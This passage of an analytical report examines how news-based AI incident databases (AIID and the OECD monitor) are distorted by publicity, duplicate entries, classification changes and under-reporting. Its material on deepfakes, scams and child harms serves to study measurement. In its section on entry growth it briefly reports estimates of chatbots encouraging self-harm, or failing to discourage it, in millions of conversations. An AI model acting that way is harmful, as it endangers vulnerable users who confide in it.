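The two time terms allow for a trend that speeds up or slows down. The exposure term has a fixed weight of one, on the assumption that incidents double when exposure doubles. The coefficient b₃ estimates how incidents vary with searches when time and exposure stay the same.

The estimated coefficient was 0.633, with a standard error of 0.408. Since e^0.633 is about 1.88, a month with searches one standard deviation higher (about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale) would have about 88% more incidents. The 95% interval for the coefficient is −0.17 to 1.43, so the data are compatible with anything from 15% fewer incidents to 4.2 times as many (p = 0.121).

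The interval may be too wide. The researchers allowed more random variation in the model than the best-fitting value because they needed rougher data for a later step, and the counts then varied only about half as much as the model predicted. A common correction would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 3.3, which excludes the value for no effect. However, failing to allow for similarities between neighboring months could make the interval too narrow.

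A precise estimate would still not isolate notoriety bias, because incidents themselves cause searches. When sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people searched for "deepfake" because of the incident. Better deepfake tools could also increase both harm and curiosity in the same month without changing the share of incidents that AIID captures. Some people searching for "deepfake" may also have been looking for software to make one.

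GitHub stars partly measure attention rather than use, because a programmer may star a tool after reading about it and never run it. Adjusting for stars may therefore remove some of the effect that the regression is meant to find. Stars also miss deepfakes made with commercial apps. The researchers scaled the exposure index to run from 10 to 100, which sets the highest month at ten times the lowest however much the stars grew. Because the model uses the logarithm of exposure, that choice affects the results.

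After the regression, the researchers looked for a lasting shift in the remaining variation, which they call media-adjusted risk. They found one in March 2022 and linked it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. That date looks too early for Roop, which, according to the paper's appendix, triggered a "viral explosion" in 2023.

The date of the shift is also uncertain. Other versions of the analysis put it in September 2021 or February 2022, and in a finer division of the data, the adjusted risk does not rise above its average until January 2023. The shift may not reflect a change in risk. Google searches measure the public's interest, so adjusting for them does not remove the effect of changes in what journalists cover or what AIID's editors look for.

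### From a blog post to a headline

On February 2, 2026, AIID published Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November to January. The blog post included a section titled "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The study was Atherton's blog post, an informal review of 108 incidents that AIID had added over three months, some of which had happened much earlier. Atherton described recurring types of scam and gave examples, but did not estimate how common deepfake fraud was or how quickly it was growing.

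AIID had gathered those incidents mostly from the news, and news outlets then reported its summary of them. After seeing such a headline, a reader may be more likely to recognize a fake celebrity endorsement, and an editor may be more likely to assign a story about one. Either could lead to more AIID entries, which could then support another headline.

There is no clear sign that this has happened yet. Scams made up 20% of the incidents added from February to April (22 of 109) and 18% of those added from May to July (27 of 148). The search through Kosovo's news, which turned up mostly political videos, may have lowered the later share.

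## The OECD monitor: more incidents, a smaller share of AI news

Software collects articles for AIM, and language models classify which ones describe harm. No volunteers submit stories and no editor searches Kosovo's news for earlier cases, so one person's interests have little effect on the totals. Heavy coverage of a single subject can still raise the totals, because every entry starts as a cluster of news articles.

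### From news articles to entries

The articles come from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves about 1,000 events a day that are tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. According to the OECD, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, uses a summary of each event to filter out those that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

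The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o labels an event an incident but two of the event's three articles describe only a possible harm, the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, AIM drops the event. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles by different outlets, favoring the outlets that rank highest in their countries.

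The last step is meant to prevent duplicates. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are most similar. AIM then uses the o3-mini model to check whether the new event belongs with any of them and, if not, creates a new entry.

The OECD's description of its method gives the number of new entries as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The running totals suggest a number in between. AIM listed about 15,355 incidents and hazards in late May 2026, about 18,434 by mid-October and about 19,660 on December 5. Assuming that few of the additions were older events, it grew by about 21 entries a day over the summer and 25 a day in the autumn.

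The OECD adopted this procedure in November 2024 and is now using it to relabel earlier entries, which were classified with older machine-learning techniques. A chart that spans that date may show a jump caused by the change in software, and its early years may change as the relabeling proceeds. The OECD mentions relabeling only the incidents and hazards it had already collected. If it does not also re-examine events that the old software rejected, some early harms will stay missing and the growth since then will look too steep.

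### How one story becomes several entries

AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A death linked to a chatbot may return to the news when the family sues, the company responds and the case settles, often months apart. The check for duplicates should catch some of these stories, but a summary of a lawsuit may not closely resemble a summary of the death that led to it. Famous cases get the most follow-up stories, so publicity can raise the number of entries per event even if AIM captures no additional events. At AIID, an editor would normally file the same articles under the existing incident.

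The number of entries can grow much faster than the number of cases behind them. In the chatbot data that Mengesha and colleagues examined, entries on self-harm grew almost tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the number of identifiable cases grew from one to three.

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the harm without using news reports. They combined figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and with the company's tests of how well its models respond. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it applies one company's data to every chatbot. Most such conversations also do not end in an injury that a newspaper would cover. Even so, the estimate grew about 1.7 times, far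 less than tenfold.

Publicity can also add entries through AIM's hazards, because a warning about a future harm can qualify as one. In early December 2026, US authorities and technology companies warned that advances in AI could threaten widely used encryption. A hand count of the 20 newest entries on the OECD's *AIM* site, all dated December 4 or 5, finds six that stem at least partly from concern about encryption:

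- a fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000
- the same fall in Bitcoin again
- a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard called P-256
- a $10 million fund from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to prepare for the threat
- pressure on banks to upgrade their encryption
- security gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic, an entry that also concerns the theft of their models

AIM labeled all six as hazards, half of the 12 hazards among the 20 entries. Three of the other hazards were general warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. The tally is not an OECD statistic, and it covers two days when encryption was prominent in the news. It shows that one set of warnings can produce several entries, but not how much such clusters add to AIM over a year.

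Most of the six are not duplicates in the ordinary sense, because they describe separate events, such as Google and Mozilla dropping a standard and Binance setting up a fund. But these events were reactions to a threat that was already known. A drug-safety database that worked this way might hold three entries in which no patient was injured: one for a regulator's alert, another for the fall in the manufacturer's share price and a third for a hospital's decision to stop using the drug.

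The two Bitcoin entries have the same date, so the four-day limit cannot explain why AIM's duplicate check failed to join them. On the same list, AIM also wrongly combined news about a Samsung robot, Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots and a Chinese company's military robots in one entry.

Counting only incidents would remove all six encryption entries, but the boundary between incidents and hazards is blurred. AIM classified a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff stopped the victim from losing any money. It classified the Bitcoin sell-off, in which investors did lose money, as a hazard because nobody had broken any encryption. At least two of the eight incidents also describe trends rather than particular events. One covers AI-enabled fraud that costs Brazil up to an estimated 57.8 billion reais a year, and it counts as one incident, the same as a South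 Korean student cheating in an exam.

### What dividing by AI news corrects

AIM added an average of about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD notes beside its chart that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The pace since May 2026, about 670 entries a month, may not be directly comparable with the pace in 2025, because it includes hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues checked AIM earlier in the year, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If new entries had the same mix, about 420 of them a month would be incidents, which is still faster than in 2025.

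Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news corrects for a general rise in interest. If newspapers cover every kind of AI story twice as often, both the incidents and the total double, and the share stays the same. The correction also helps if Event Registry starts to follow more outlets, as long as the new ones carry a similar mix of stories. The reporting odds ratio is also based on shares, so it cancels out general publicity too.

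Measuring incidents as a share of AI news does not correct for publicity about a particular harm. After a widely reported chatbot death, journalists may look for similar cases without writing any more about chip factories or new models, so the share rises. A boom in stories about AI investment lowers the share, even if AI is causing just as much harm as before.

The volume of AI news doesn't measure exposure either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending into an index of frontier AI use, which rose about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025. The index is crude and covers only part of what AIM tracks, but AI news would be a good substitute for use only if it had grown about as fast.

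The share can also fall while harm grows. In the earlier invented example, a product's yearly count rose from 10 to 30 because its use doubled and the database began to capture 15% of harmful events instead of 10%. If AI news grew from 1,000 events to 4,000 over the same period, the product's share would fall from 1% to 0.75%, although the number of people harmed had doubled and the danger per use had not changed. The raw count would overstate the growth in harm, and a reader relying on the share could wrongly conclude that harm had declined.

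### When failures stop being news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health. It finds that some themes account for a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme may decline because its failures are no longer novel. For example, a robotaxi blocking an intersection was news when few people had seen a robotaxi, but is probably less newsworthy now.

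But shares add up to 100%, so a surge of deepfake stories lowers the share of every other theme, even if coverage of those themes does not change. Suppose self-driving cars account for 20 of 100 entries in one month and 30 of 300 in a later one. Their share falls from 20% to 10%, even though entries about them rise by half.

We can't tell whether each failure now gets less coverage without knowing the number of failures. Driving has certainly increased. Waymo announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, according to posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. If entries grew more slowly than miles, either the cars became safer or journalists covered a smaller share of their failures. The comparison with California's collision reports had the same problem.

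*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which discusses AIID but not AIM, suggests that growing under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of public attention. It measures neither effect and refers readers to the papers by Mengesha, Abraham and their colleagues.

Those papers give good reasons to think news-based databases miss most harm, but not that they miss a growing share of it. Abraham and colleagues say media-reported data underrepresent minor events, and Mengesha and colleagues say the databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. Under-reporting hides growth only if the share of events captured falls, and neither paper measures how that share has changed.

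The insurance paper's data contain a hint that AIID may be falling behind. From 2023 to 2025, AIID's incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled, while lawsuits over such systems roughly tripled. The paper's overall incident index, which also includes figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish on things like banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, grew 3.8 times. Without AIID, the index grew 5.9 times, and none of its remaining sources depends on journalists finding a story interesting.

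But these sources have biases too. A company that invests in detecting abuse will find more of it, and the number of lawsuits depends on how willing lawyers are to bring new kinds of cases. Many of the suits concern copyright, so they need not follow the same trend as scams or injuries. Growing under-reporting would produce a gap like the one between these sources and AIID, but the gap is weak evidence that under-reporting outweighs attention.

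If under-reporting is growing, as suspected, the paper's main finding is weaker. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, which the paper interprets as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. Growing under-reporting would produce some of that fall even if reliability stayed the same, but it would have to be severe to produce all of it. AIID's incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. If the danger per dollar had stayed constant, the probability that AIID records an incident would have had to drop by more than 90% in two years.

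### Harms that do not make an event

Some harms are unlikely to appear in either database, because AIM requires an event that several articles can describe and AIID requires a specific incident. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of AIID's incidents, warns that rating them one by one misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

The records on children show how this affects the apparent mix of harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from AIM. Sexualization was the most common direct harm in its category, with 316 incidents. Another 131 involved sexual exploitation, and 79 involved addiction or compulsive use. No incidents were classified as desensitization, although the classification included it.

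Jiao and colleagues caution that this order reflects what reaches the public. Fake nude images of a classmate can lead to a police investigation, a school statement and a news story. A child who becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months may never have a conversation that breaks the company's rules, and there may be no single reportable event. The researchers consider such dependency an important harm to development, but they cannot tell from their data whether it is rarer than sexualization.

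Technical failures inside companies are also easy to miss. The insurance paper notes that businesses have reason to keep them quiet to protect their reputations, so nobody outside knows how often AI fails there. Mengesha and colleagues add that incidents related to terrorism may stay out of the press for national security reasons.

AIM covers incidents well beyond the English-speaking world. Of the 20 entries from early December, eight were filed under places other than the United States and Britain, including Hungary, Vietnam and Brazil. Mengesha and colleagues still expect English-language cases to be overrepresented in both databases, especially when the victims have money and a public voice. As an example of a harm unlikely to be included, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue,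 no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.
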